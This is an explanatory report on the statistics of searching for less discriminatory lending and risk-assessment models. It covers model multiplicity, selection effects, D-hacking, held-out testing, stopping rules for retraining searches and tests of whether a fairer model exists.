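If disparity depends on accidents of training, a lender could average the accidents away instead of picking a lucky one. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, tried this. They trained many models on resampled data and asked how often two of them agree about the same person, a quantity they call self-consistency. If $B_1$ of $B$ models approve someone and $B_0$ refuse, the estimate is

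$$\widehat{SC}=1-\frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}.$$

It equals 1 when all models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. With random forests on the COMPAS data, about half the defendants scored below 0.7. Nearly a quarter were close to 0.5, so their predictions depended largely on which model the developer happened to train.

As a remedy, Cooper and colleagues let 101 models vote and make no prediction when self-consistency falls below a chosen level, such as 0.75. At 0.75, the method abstains when more than 14 models disagree with the majority. In a variant, each voter is itself an average of many models, so fewer votes are close. They report that nearly all the standard benchmarks are then "close-to-fair" without any fairness method. They suspect that many of the large gaps in earlier research came from testing only a few models.

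Averaging did not always narrow the gap, though. The table gives differences in error rates between groups, in percentage points.

| Data and error measured | Single models, on average | Vote with abstention | Vote of averaged models with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, false negatives by sex | 6.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| COMPAS, false positives by race | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| HMDA, false negatives by ethnicity | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

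On HMDA the false negative rate fell for both groups, but it fell further for non-Hispanic applicants, so the gap grew. The figures also leave out everyone on whom the method abstained, though a lender still has to decide about them. On Adult, simple voting would have been wrong about nearly 40 percent of those people, while single models were wrong about 17 percent of everyone.

A model that owes its small gap to luck in training still has that gap, as the full-population measurements of Hays and colleagues confirm. These results therefore don't undercut the search for such a model, even though they suggest that an unusual gap is just noise in training. But Cooper and colleagues do show that the baseline needs scrutiny. If a lender's current model happens to have an unusually large gap, part of any improvement is only a return to the average, and the lender could get that part by averaging,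 without selecting a single model.

The "close-to-fair" finding from Cooper and colleagues concerns errors, and groups with equal error rates can still have very different approval rates if their repayment rates differ. Hays and colleagues found an average gap of 19 points in favourable predictions with random forests on the same New York mortgage data. The two studies compared different groups, so their figures are not directly comparable, but averaging models can't remove a gap that nearly all of them share.

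### Changing the method instead of the seed

Retraining may also change disparity much less than the choices developers make on purpose. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, recommend a "horizontal search", which compares different kinds of model before tuning any one of them. They tested five kinds on US mortgage data from 2021. The gap in false positive rates (here, wrongly predicted denials) between White and Black applicants was 4 points for a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the outcomes of the most similar past applicants, 10 for logistic regression and 43 for a random forest.

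The random forest was also the most accurate of the five, so the comparison is not at equal accuracy. Samad and colleagues report a single gap for each method, with no measure of how much it would change on retraining. They also assume that every approved loan was repaid and every denied applicant would have defaulted, so "accuracy" here means agreement with lenders' past decisions.

In Hays and colleagues' experiments on HMDA, switching from logistic regression to boosted trees lowered the average disparity from 30.0 to 19.4 points and raised accuracy from 73.4 to 78.0 percent. This reduction in disparity is about twice what the best of 100 retrained logistic regressions would achieve. Fairness-aware training of logistic regressions with Fairlearn, a software package that can limit the gap in selection rates, lowered the average disparity to 24.1 points with almost no change in accuracy.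 A lender that only changes seeds may therefore miss larger reductions from changing the model type or training method. But it can't rely on the method that did best in another study, because random forests had the largest gaps in one of these studies and some of the smallest in the other.

In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) varied nine design choices, including the features, model type and cutoff, and trained all 61,440 combinations to predict who has public health insurance. The largest gap between any two racial groups in either true or false positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 percentage points, often among models with similar predictive performance. When they repeated the experiment with five different seeds, the overall range and the ranking of the design choices hardly changed.

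That range probably overstates how much the models differ. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01 percent of the training data, so it must have had at most a few members in the test data. In a group that small, one person's prediction can move the group's rate by tens of percentage points. The most influential choice was how to split people between training and test data, which alone explained 37.5 percent of the variation. This split affects who is in the test data as well as what the model learns.

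Simson and colleagues' second experiment fits this explanation. They scored each model in 28 ways, changing only which people they counted and how they grouped them. For 94.5 percent of the models, the gap varied by at least 90 points across these scorings. They call deliberate use of this freedom "fairness hacking" and warn developers not to simply pick the combination with the best score.

### When the trained model stays the same

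A trained model's decisions can still vary because computers round numbers in different ways. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, ran fixed models on different hardware and at different levels of precision. A faster arithmetic mode on two graphics cards changed 41 and 39 of a language model's 204,204 decisions, and only about 22 of those decisions changed on both cards. No logistic regression or boosted tree decisions changed when only the arithmetic differed. None of these changes altered the result of a fairness test that Zhang and Chu had specified in advance, although with survey weights one gap moved from 4.999 to 5.01 points, crossing their 5-point limit.

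Compressing a model to run more cheaply had larger effects. When Zhang and Chu ran a bigger language model in an 8-bit format, it predicted that 54 percent of people had jobs instead of 45 percent, and the gap between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points. But when they adjusted the cutoff so that both versions selected the same number of people, the gap was 5.4 points, and the remaining difference between the versions was within the range of chance. Most of the apparent improvement came from selecting more people. The same thing can happen when a lender compares retrained models, so the lender should compare them at the same approval rate or at least report both rates.

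### The people whose decisions change

Choosing a different model changes who gets a loan. In the earlier table, at least ten people in group A lose approval and at least ten in group B gain it when Model 2 replaces Model 1. In its review of this debate, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that a decision is hard to justify on its merits when it depends on which of several equally defensible models a firm uses. Cooper and colleagues object that choosing among equally accurate models only moves the arbitrariness from training to selection.

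The usual reply is that many models are equally accurate, as Laufer and colleagues and others describe, and the lender has to use one of them. The lender's baseline model also depends on a particular random seed and data sample, so keeping it is no less arbitrary for the people it refuses. A smaller disparity is at least a reason to prefer one model to another.

That reply is a good defence of replacing the baseline, but it does not justify every decision that changes. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants and a new model changes 100 decisions in each. In group A, 50 people gain approval and 50 lose it. In group B, which the change was meant to help, 65 gain it and 35 lose it. The gap in approval rates shrinks by 3 percentage points, but that does not explain why those 35 people in group B lost approval.

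How much this matters depends partly on what other lenders do. Samad and colleagues cite the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who argue that arbitrariness becomes a serious concern when the same kind of system is so widespread that it shuts the same people out everywhere. Someone refused a loan because of one lender's random seed can apply to another lender, but that won't help if the other lender uses the same model.

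A lender can also limit the number of unexplained changes by choosing the model that changes the fewest decisions among those with similarly small gaps, or by sending applicants whom the models classify differently to a human reviewer. It is uncertain whether a reviewer would make those decisions less arbitrary, because researchers have rarely tested how much differences between models affect the decisions of people who use them (*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*).

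## Held-out tests: how much of the gain reaches new people from the same population

A smaller measured gap can justify changing the decisions people receive only if the gap is also smaller among future applicants. Retrained models vary in their gaps, and how much a lender can use that variation to reduce the gap among future applicants depends on how well it can identify the better models from its evaluation data.

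### Why the best-looking model disappoints

Suppose the true disparities of the lender's 100 versions average 12 points, with a standard deviation of 1 point, about the spread Hays and colleagues found for logistic regression on the Adult data. Suppose also that each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.4 points (a variance of 0.0002). The lender would get errors of this size if it tested each version on a separate sample of about 2,450 people per group.

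Expressed as proportions, the true disparities have a variance of 0.0001, so the measured ones have a variance of 0.0003 and a standard deviation of 1.73 points. If the true disparities and the errors both follow normal distributions, the lowest of 100 measurements is on average 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. The best-looking version therefore appears to improve on the average version by 4.3 points. But real differences account for only a third of the variance in the measurements, so on average only a third of the apparent gain is real:

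$$\text{real gain}=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_N^2}\times\text{apparent gain}=\frac{0.0001}{0.0003}\times 4.3\approx 1.4\text{ points}.$$

Here $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the true disparities and $\sigma_N^2$ is the variance of the errors. The lender sees a gap of 7.7 points but should expect about 10.6 among new people from the same population. With 100 times as much evaluation data, the error variance falls to 0.000002, and the apparent and real gains are both about 2.5 points, which is the most the lender can expect from choosing among 100 versions with this much true variation.

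The selection effect harms the lender's forecast more than its choice of version. The version with the lowest measured gap is still the best guess, and even the noisy search produces an average gain of 1.4 points.

These figures depend on the normality assumption. If a few versions had much smaller true gaps than the rest, the winner would often be one of them and would keep more of its apparent gain. If no version had a true gap below 10 points, a measured gap of 7 would be at least 3 points too low. For any pattern of true gaps, if the errors are roughly normal, the winner's measured gap among $k$ versions is too low by at most $\sigma_N\sqrt{2\ln k}$ on average. This limit is crude. In the example it is 4.3 points, while the measured gap is actually too low by 2.9 points on average. The limit grows slowly with $k$, reaching 6.1 points for 10,000 versions.

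The example also assumes that the errors are independent. If the lender tests every version on the same people, the error that all versions share cancels in the comparison, and the remaining error comes from people the versions classify differently. If each group has $n$ people and any two versions disagree about a share $d$ of them, the remaining error in each version has a variance of roughly $d/n$. The second row of this table assumes that $d$ is 10 percent.

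| Evaluation data | Apparent gain (points) | Real gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples of 2,450 per group | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| The same 2,450 per group for every version | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Separate samples of 245,000 per group | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Hays and colleagues gave each model its own random split of the data, so some of the differences in measured disparity came from who happened to be in each evaluation set. A lender should therefore compare all its versions of a model on the same evaluation set.

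Dataset size also matters. In Gillis and colleagues' audits of logistic regressions, the alternative kept about three quarters of its advantage on the FICO test data, but less than a fifth on the much smaller German Credit data.

### A retraining search with untouched test data

Laufer and colleagues simulated the lender's search on two datasets and measured the result on people whose data the search had not used. They used 32,561 records and four features from the Adult data (marital status, weekly hours, education and type of employer), and 1,000 records and five features from German Credit. The groups were men and women.

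They divided each dataset into training, evaluation and test data. For each setting in the table below, they trained 10,000 models, either by resampling the training data with replacement or, for random forests only, by changing the random seed. A simulated search drew up to 100 of these models, chose the one with the smallest disparity on the evaluation data and recorded its results on the test data. They repeated this 2,000 times for each search size and compared the chosen model with the average of the models drawn. The baseline was a typical retrained model, so a firm whose current model is already better than typical would gain less.

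The table gives the changes on the test data in percentage points. Utility is again the true positive rate minus a weighted false positive rate. An asterisk marks changes that had the same sign in at least 95 percent of the repetitions.

| Data and model | What varied | Change in disparity | Change in utility | Chosen model also best on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | Sample | −4.53* | −1.10 | 73.1% |
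| Adult, logistic regression | Sample | −1.70* | −1.89* | 63.9% |
| Adult, random forest | Seed | −0.58* | +1.30* | 29.8% |
| Adult, random forest | Sample | −0.96* | +1.19* | 37.4% |
| German Credit, decision tree | Sample | −0.19 | −0.08 | 1.05% |
| German Credit, logistic regression | Sample | −1.36 | −0.61 | 1.75% |
| German Credit, random forest | Seed | +0.15 | −0.32 | 0.40% |
| German Credit, random forest | Sample | −0.61 | +0.34 | 1.25% |

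Disparity fell in all four Adult settings. On German Credit, none of the changes was significant, and in one setting the average disparity rose slightly. Laufer and colleagues attribute this to the small sample and the models' very small initial disparity.

The random forests gained utility as their disparity shrank, but the logistic regression on Adult lost 1.9 points of utility for a 1.7-point reduction in disparity, so it would not count as an LDA if equal performance were strictly required. The search compared versions only on disparity, whereas a lender would first discard those below an accuracy floor. That would leave fewer to choose from and probably make the reduction smaller.

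The last column shows how often the search picked the model that was best on the test data. A random pick from 100 models would be right 1 percent of the time. On Adult, the search was right in 30 to 73 percent of cases, so the models' ranking was largely the same on the evaluation and test data. One likely reason is that the models use only four features, so many people have the same values for all of them. If retraining changes the decision for married graduates who work 40 hours a week in the private sector, it does so in both data sets. The rankings may agree less for a lender that uses hundreds of detailed features. On German Credit, the rates were close to 1 percent, so the evaluation data barely helped find the best model.

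A search can be worthwhile without finding the best model. The random forest searches on Adult missed it in most repetitions and still reduced the gap. The chance of finding it also falls as a search considers more models. Some legal scholars propose penalising firms that considered and rejected a model that later proves less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues advise against this because a firm that searches in good faith will therefore often reject such a model.

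The asterisks are weaker evidence than they appear. All 2,000 repetitions drew from the same 10,000 models and used the same split of the data, so the intervals reflect which models a search drew, but not how the result would change with different test people. If a fifth of each dataset went to testing, the German Credit test set would include about 60 women, and changing one woman's decision would move the gap by about 1.6 points, more than any change in the German Credit rows. The Adult test set would include about 2,150 women, and the 0.58-point reduction from changing seeds would amount to about 12 women's decisions. The reduction for decision trees would amount to nearly 100 women's decisions, so the choice of test people is much less likely to explain it.

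### D-hacking and the luck of the split

The term D-hacking comes from *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) and is modelled on p-hacking, where a researcher tries different analyses until one yields a statistically significant result. A developer who tries many models and reports the one with the smallest gap makes a similar mistake, even with honest intentions, by treating a gap that may be small only by chance in that sample as evidence about the population. A firm could also do this deliberately to make a discriminatory model look fair.

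They ran two experiments, the second of which applies the models to a different population. In the first, they trained four types of model with Fairlearn to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women. They randomly split each dataset (2,754 Boston mortgage applications from HMDA, and German Credit) ten times, training on 80 percent of the data and testing on the rest. Logistic regression had the largest average gap on both datasets. The table compares the averages with the results on the single split where logistic regression had its smallest gap.

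| Model type | HMDA, average of ten splits | HMDA, that split | German Credit, average of ten splits | German Credit, that split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.61 | 12.79 | 8.92 | 6.27 |
| Logistic regression | 20.08 | 6.74 | 9.22 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 9.47 | 10.92 | 8.59 | 3.59 |
| Support vector machine | 9.01 | 8.40 | 8.13 | 5.01 |

On HMDA, logistic regression's average gap was about twice that of the other model types, yet it looked like the fairest of the four on this split. Its accuracy there was 92.6 percent, close to its average of 92.3, so a developer who checked accuracy would have noticed nothing unusual. Neural networks were just as unstable. The network with the largest average gap on HMDA, 10.8 points, had a gap of only 0.7 points on one split.

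The German Credit columns are weaker evidence that a developer could pick the wrong type. Each test set had 200 people, about 60 of them women. If a model approved 70 percent of both groups in the population, chance would still produce an average measured gap between 5 and 6 points, because the measure ignores which group has the higher approval rate. Differences of about a point between the four averages are therefore little evidence of which type is worst. The columns do show that a reported gap of 0.8 points on 200 people is almost no evidence of fairness.

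Even on HMDA, we cannot tell from the experiment whether the logistic regression with the 6.74-point gap was a better model or was just tested on a favourable sample, because each split changes both the training data and the test data. Testing all ten models on the same new sample would show which. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) separates the two sources of variation by comparing how much a gap varies when a developer retrains on each new sample of 1,000 people with how much it varies when the developer keeps one model and changes only the sample.

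### A recidivism tool and other recent tests

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) looked for a less discriminatory replacement for RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia use to assess the risk that a released person will return to prison. Their baseline was a scoring system with whole-number weights, trained without regard to group differences. Among scoring systems with nearly the same training error, they collected 78 with small gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They then gave each person the lowest risk score that any of the 78 produced.

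| | Baseline, training data | Fairer pool, training data | Baseline, test data | Fairer pool, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in false positive rates (points) | 30.1 | 14.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Gap in false negative rates (points) | 15.7 | 8.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Balanced accuracy | 75.8% | 73.6% | 70.0% | 70.6% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy for people who returned to prison and its accuracy for those who did not. The pool's advantage in false positives shrank from 15.9 points to 2.0, and its advantage in false negatives disappeared. The baseline's false positive gap fell from 30.1 to 2.5 points, which left almost nothing to reduce, so the selection effect cannot be the main reason for the decline.

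The training data cover everyone released from 2010 to 2014, but for 2015 to 2018 they include only people who had already returned to prison. The test data cover everyone released in 2019. The results therefore combine the effect of testing on new people with the effects of a later year and selective labels.

The remaining 2-point advantage is also uncertain. The baseline's gap on the test data had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across ten random seeds. The test data covered 1,881 people, and if the share of women was the same as in the whole dataset, only about 70 were women. Changing the prediction for one woman could then move women's false positive rate by more than a point. The pool also flagged fewer people than the baseline, which may account for some of the difference in gaps. It wrongly flagged 27.8 percent of the people who did not return to prison, compared with 43.0 percent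 for the baseline, but it missed 31.1 percent of those who did, compared with 17.0 percent.

Developers can also overfit a disparity during training, before they compare any models. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained neural networks on the COMPAS data and found larger gaps between men and women on test data than on training data, especially when they had few training records. Some methods that penalise the disparity during training doubled this difference compared with ordinary training. Their mathematical bound on the difference depends on the sizes $n_0$ and $n_1$ of the two groups through

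$$\frac{1}{n_0+2}+\frac{1}{n_1+2},$$

which is smallest when the groups are equal. With 2,000 people in total, a division into 1,900 and 100 makes this term about five times as large as an even division does.

The bound also grows with the amount of information the model contains about the people in the training data. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) similarly finds that a gap measured on the training data reliably carries over to the population if this information grows more slowly than the number of records and neither group is a vanishingly small share of the population. This helps explain why retraining and choosing is a relatively safe way to search. Choosing one of 100 finished models can convey at most $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats of information about the evaluation data, while training a network to reduce its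 disparity on those data could convey far more.

Using held-out data can also correct a method that seems to fail. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested, in eight applications, a method that adjusts the cutoffs of finished models. The method reduced the gap in 9 of 14 cases with a starting gap above 20 points. Each of the other five results reversed when the researchers either required a minimum group size or set the cutoffs on held-out data. Where the gap started below 5 points, the method widened it in 3 of 4 cases. Like the German Credit results, this suggests that a developer gains little by trying to reduce a gap that is already small.

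### What each remedy corrects

Separate test data correct the forecast. In the worked example, the lender would measure a gap of about 10.6 points on average instead of 7.7, provided it tested only the version it had already chosen. If it used the result to reject that version and choose another, the test data would become evaluation data and the selection effect would return. Test data do not improve the choice of version, and each borrower set aside for testing leaves one fewer for comparing versions.

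Testing over repeated splits, as in cross-validation, makes the result depend less on who happens to be in one test set. Black, Gillis and Hall recommend it because developers already do it for accuracy. It would have exposed the problem with logistic regression on HMDA. But it works better for choosing a type of model than for choosing among retrained versions of one type, because each new split trains a new model. If seed 17 gives the smallest gap on one split, that is little reason to expect it to do so on another. The splits also share most of their records, so ten splits provide much less evidence than ten independent samples.

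A paired interval shows how much the retained advantage could change with different test people. Suppose the lender tests its old and new models on the same 1,000 people per group, the models disagree on 10 percent of them, and the new model's gap is 4 points smaller. A 95 percent interval for the advantage then runs from about 1.2 to 6.8 points. If the lender treated the two gaps as coming from separate samples, the interval would run from about −2 to 10, and the lender could not rule out that the new model was worse. The lender has to compute the interval on test data, because on the evaluation data the selection effect would shift the whole interval in the new model's favour.

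When groups are small, intervals are often too wide to show whether a difference is real. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) audited models on 20 random splits of COMPAS and Adult. For one small group, a rule that flags any gap above a fixed threshold found a violation in about half the splits, while a test based on intervals gave the same result on all 20. Wide intervals make such consistency easy to achieve, because few gaps would count as violations. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* cites an earlier speech recognition benchmark in which only 5 of 36 comparisons between models on accent, and none of 36 on gender, had intervals that excluded zero. On a dataset with about 11 times as many labelled recordings, 47 to 78 percent of comparisons did.

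Ensembles address training variation by averaging models, which removes unusually small gaps along with unusually large ones. Averaging is therefore an alternative to the search rather than a check on its result.

None of these methods prevents a firm from choosing its measure of disparity, its groups or its accuracy tolerance after seeing the results. Black, Gillis and Hall suggest that firms record every analysis and commit to a testing plan beforehand, though they acknowledge that such plans have limits outside experiments. A lender that has worked with the same loan records for years may already know which measure will look best. US courts have often required plaintiffs to show that a disparity is unlikely to be due to chance, and Black, Gillis and Hall argue that firms should face comparable scrutiny when they claim their models are fair.

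## Statistical methods for ending a search and for testing whether a better model exists

A firm that commits to a testing plan must also decide when to stop searching. Any retrained model might have a smaller gap than all earlier ones, so a plaintiff can always argue that one more attempt would have found an LDA. Hays and colleagues quote a complaint from a financial services blog that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". Their stopping rule addresses this complaint by letting a firm show that further retraining is unlikely to be worth the cost. Other researchers have developed methods that a plaintiff or regulator could use to show that a better model exists.

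### When another model is not worth training

The firm first specifies the cost $c$ of training one more model and the value $b$ of reducing the disparity by one point. The ratio $\gamma=c/b$ is the smallest expected reduction that justifies training another model. If a model costs 10 dollars to train and the firm values a one-point reduction at 10,000 dollars, $\gamma$ is 0.001 points. US law does not set $\gamma$. The Department of Housing and Urban Development wrote in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs" to adopt an alternative, and in 2023 that an alternative does not fail just because it costs somewhat more.

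Let $u$ be the smallest disparity so far and $Q$ the disparity of the next model. The expected gain from training that model is the probability that it beats the current best, multiplied by the average size of the improvement when it does:

$$g(u)=\underbrace{\Pr(Q<u)}_{p(u)}\times\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[u-Q\mid Q<u]}_{\mu(u)}.$$

A 2 percent chance of an improvement that averages half a point, for example, is an expected gain of 0.01 points. A firm that knew how disparity varied across retrained models could calculate this directly. Since it doesn't, it needs an upper limit on each factor. The size of the improvement can't exceed $u$, because the rule treats zero as the smallest possible disparity. For the probability, Hays and colleagues prove the following limit after $t$ models, for $t\ge 2$:

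$$\bar p_t=1-\left(\frac{t-1}{\alpha}+1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}.$$

With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the true chance of improvement stays at or below $\bar p_t$ after every model in the search. Statisticians call this limit anytime-valid. An ordinary limit holds only if the firm chooses the number of models in advance. A firm that checked an ordinary limit after each model and stopped when the result suited it would have many chances to be wrong.

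The proof can be told as a story about a gambler. If the best model so far is at the 3rd percentile of all the models that the training procedure could produce, the next one has a 3 percent chance of beating it. Before each model, the gambler bets that it will not fall in the best share $\theta$ of the distribution. At fair odds, a win multiplies the stake by $1/(1-\theta)$ and a loss wipes it out. The gambler starts with one dollar, spread evenly over all values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1. If the best of $t$ models is at percentile $V$ (as a fraction), every bet with $\theta$ below $V$ has survived, and together they are worth

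$$\int_0^{V}\frac{d\theta}{(1-\theta)^t}=\frac{(1-V)^{-(t-1)}-1}{t-1}.$$

By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar has probability at most $\alpha$ of ever reaching $1/\alpha$ dollars. Setting the gambler's wealth equal to $1/\alpha$ and solving for $V$ gives $\bar p_t$.

The algorithm is then short:

1. Train a model with a procedure chosen in advance, discard it if it falls below the accuracy floor, and measure its disparity.
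2. Update the smallest disparity so far, $u$.
3. Stop if $u\times\bar p_t$ is below $\gamma$. Otherwise, train another model.

Suppose the best disparity is 0.10, or 10 points, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. After 101 models, $(100/0.05+1)^{-1/100}$ is about 0.927, so the chance of improvement is at most 7.3 percent and the expected gain is at most 0.73 points. If the best disparity stays at 10 points, the limit on expected gain falls below 0.1 points after 985 models. The third column below gives the average chance that the next model is the best so far, which is $1/(t+1)$ because each of the $t+1$ models is equally likely to be the best.

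| Models trained | Limit on chance of improvement | Average chance of improvement | Limit on expected gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 41% | 8.3% | 4.1 |
| 61 | 11% | 1.6% | 1.1 |
| 101 | 7.3% | 1.0% | 0.73 |
| 985 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.10 |

In all of Hays and colleagues' experiments, actual gains shrank much faster than the calculated limits. The expected gain fell to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models, and in several experiments it was extremely small after fewer than ten. Most of the difference arises because the limit on the size of the improvement assumes that any better model could have no disparity at all. A firm can tighten this limit by making assumptions, which it would have to defend to a court. If better models are at least as rare as worse ones, the average improvement is at most $u/2$, and the example needs about 450 models instead of 985. If no model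 can have a disparity below 8 points, about 160 are enough. Hays and colleagues also tried estimating the size of the improvement from the models already trained, but this made the limits slightly worse because the estimate used up part of the allowance for error.

It makes more sense to treat $\gamma$ as a threshold for gains too small to matter, which a court or regulator could set, than as a ratio of cost to benefit. If $\gamma$ were such a ratio, setting it at 0.1 points would mean that each model costs as much as a 0.1-point reduction is worth. Under the worst-case version, 985 models would then cost as much as a 98-point reduction would be worth, although the firm has only 10 points to remove.

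Overspending matters little when training is cheap. Hays and colleagues estimate that renting servers to train their roughly four million models would cost about $165, or 0.004 cents per model, so 985 models would cost about 4 cents. They trained on small datasets, however, and a lender with millions of records would pay more per model.

Small gains per model can also add up. If true disparities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point and the firm can measure them exactly, the 101st model reduces the lowest disparity found by only about 0.004 points on average. Going from 100 models to 1,000 reduces it by about 0.7 points on average.

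### The assumption about noisy measurements

In practice, a firm applies the rule to measured disparities, which are subject to the selection effect. The guarantee then also requires that, when the search replaces one best-looking model with another, the true disparity falls on average by no more than the measured one. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, true differences were only a third as large as measured ones, so this assumption would hold. It could fail if the current model looked best by chance and the next one to replace it was likely to be of a kind with lower true disparity. The measured disparity might then fall by 0.1 points while the true disparity fell by 4 points.

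Hays and colleagues describe the assumption in words as a selection effect that does not shrink as the search continues, which agrees with this version. Their printed inequality and a step in the proof go in the opposite direction. This looks like a mistake, since the theorem needs the version in words. They also use the printed inequality when they check the assumption against their experiments, so that check is not good evidence that the condition the theorem needs holds.

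They tested the guarantee itself by simulating searches of 100 models and counting how often the true expected gain exceeded the limit at any point. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, this should happen in at most 5 percent of searches. When the simulated firm knew the true disparities, the limit failed fewer than ten times in all the simulations. With measured disparities, it failed far more often in some settings:

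| Data and method | Average disparity (points) | Searches in which the limit failed |
|---|---|---|
| HMDA, all three methods | 19.2 to 30.0 | 0% |
| Adult, boosted trees | 10.9 | 0.6% |
| Adult, logistic regression | 9.8 | 0.6% |
| Folktables, logistic regression | 7.3 | 16.1% |
| Folktables, boosted trees | 6.3 | 19.6% |
| Adult, random forest | 6.0 | 7.7% |
| Folktables, random forest | 3.2 | 38.1% |

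With fairness-aware training, the failure rate reached 48 percent. Hays and colleagues attribute this to the design of the simulation, which drew models from a fixed pool of 5,000. Often only one model in the pool had a given measured disparity, so the relation between measured and true disparities was more jagged than it would be in a real search. They may be right, but they have not tested this explanation. The table suggests that the size of the limit also matters. The limit is proportional to the smallest measured disparity, so it leaves plenty of room for error on HMDA and very little on Folktables. The absence of failures on HMDA may therefore reflect a loose limit more than a sound assumption. A lender whose measured gap is already close to zero should not rely much on the certificate.

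### What the certificate does not cover

A certificate can be valid even if the chosen model is no better than the baseline. If all the lender's versions had the same true disparity, the certificate would be correct because further retraining would achieve nothing, but the chosen model's apparent advantage would be due to chance. The lender still needs untouched test data to measure how much of the advantage remains.

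The certificate also covers only the training procedure the firm chose in advance. A certificate for logistic regression, for example, would not reflect the smaller gaps that boosted trees had on HMDA. A firm can widen the coverage by having the procedure pick a model type or its settings at random. But the firm can't use earlier results to guide later training, as many practical searches do, because the proof requires every model to come from the same distribution.

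The guarantee also does not cover biased or missing labels. The accuracy floor depends on repayment records, so a lender with misleading records may discard good models and keep bad ones. Hays and colleagues leave this problem to future work. Distribution shift is outside the guarantee too, because the expected gain refers to the population that supplied the firm's data. If next year's applicants are different, a model the firm never trained might have a much smaller disparity among them.

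Hays and colleagues present the rule as one part of a larger search. If 100 retrained models are enough, the firm can put its remaining effort into other features or methods. They suggest that a regulator might even criticise a firm that trained a million models when 100 would have achieved nearly the same result.

### Testing whether the current model can be improved

A plaintiff needs evidence of the opposite kind, that the firm could have done better. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, provide a statistical test for this. Its null hypothesis, the claim that the analyst tries to reject, is that no model in a chosen class improves on the current one by a stated amount. Write $A^r$ and $A^b$ for a model's accuracy in the two groups and $F$ for its disparity, with 0 for the current model and 1 for the alternative. An improvement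 must satisfy all three conditions:

$$\frac{A_1^r}{A_0^r}>1+\Delta_r,\qquad \frac{A_1^b}{A_0^b}>1+\Delta_b,\qquad \frac{F_1}{F_0}<1-\Delta_f.$$

With $\Delta_f=0.25$, a lender's 12-point gap would have to fall below 9 points. Being able to choose $\Delta_f$ is useful because US courts disagree about whether the size of a reduction matters.

If both accuracy margins are zero, the alternative must be more accurate than the current model in each group. Model 2 in the first table of this report would not qualify as an improvement on Model 1, because the two are equally accurate in each group. An analyst looking for LDAs among equally accurate models should therefore set the accuracy margins slightly below zero, which the definition allows. A margin of −0.01 would permit a relative loss of accuracy of 1 percent.

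The test has four steps:

1. Split the data at random into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find a promising alternative by any search method, such as retraining many models and picking the one with the smallest gap.
3. Use the second part to test each of the three conditions, and keep the largest of the three p-values. (A p-value measures how surprising the result would be if the null hypothesis were true, with small values being more surprising.)
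4. Repeat with new random splits, and reject the null hypothesis if the median p-value is below $\alpha/2$, or 0.025 for a test at the 5 percent level.

Because step 3 uses held-out data, a rejection is evidence that a better model exists and that its advantage extends to new people from the same population.

Repeating the split makes the test harder to manipulate. An analyst who needed only one favourable split could secretly keep trying until the p-value fell below 0.05. If the attempts were independent, 14 of them would give a better than even chance of a false finding. Real splits share many records, so the chance grows more slowly. Auerbach and colleagues prove that, with enough splits, the median is harder to manipulate than a single result. Using the median requires the stricter threshold. If each split produces a false rejection with probability at most $\alpha$, the expected share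 of splits that do so is at most $\alpha$, and the probability that at least half do so is at most $2\alpha$.

They applied the test to an algorithm that a hospital used to choose patients for automatic enrolment in an intensive care programme. They rejected the null hypothesis and found that the hospital could reduce the disparity substantially without making the predictions less accurate. They could not establish that a large gain in accuracy was possible without increasing the disparity.

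A failure to reject is much less informative than a rejection, because the search in step 2 may have missed a better model or the second part of the data may have been too small to confirm it. Even in large samples, the test is sure to detect an improvement only if the search method is sure to find one. A lender therefore can't treat a failure to reject as proof that no LDA exists. A rejection doesn't validate a particular replacement either, because each split of the data may produce a different one. Auerbach and colleagues recommend running the search again on all the data to get a single model, but this leaves no unused records to test it on.

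### When outcomes are missing

Auerbach and colleagues assume that the analyst knows everyone's outcome, whereas a lender knows only whether its borrowers repaid. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, extend this kind of test to such "selective labels". They describe each model by its error rate in each of two groups and its disparity. A model is on the "fairness-accuracy frontier" if no other model can improve one of these three numbers without worsening another. Their null hypothesis is that the current model is on the frontier, so that no LDA exists. Their definition of an LDA is broader than usual because it includes a more accurate model with the same disparity.

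Their first approach makes no assumption about the missing outcomes. The disparity in selection rates is known without them, so only the error rates are uncertain. A refused applicant's missing outcome affects the comparison only if the current model and a challenger make different decisions about that applicant. One of them must then be right, and the assumption most favourable to the current model is that the current model is. The analyst therefore fills in every missing outcome with the current model's prediction, so a challenger that still wins would win whatever the true outcomes were.

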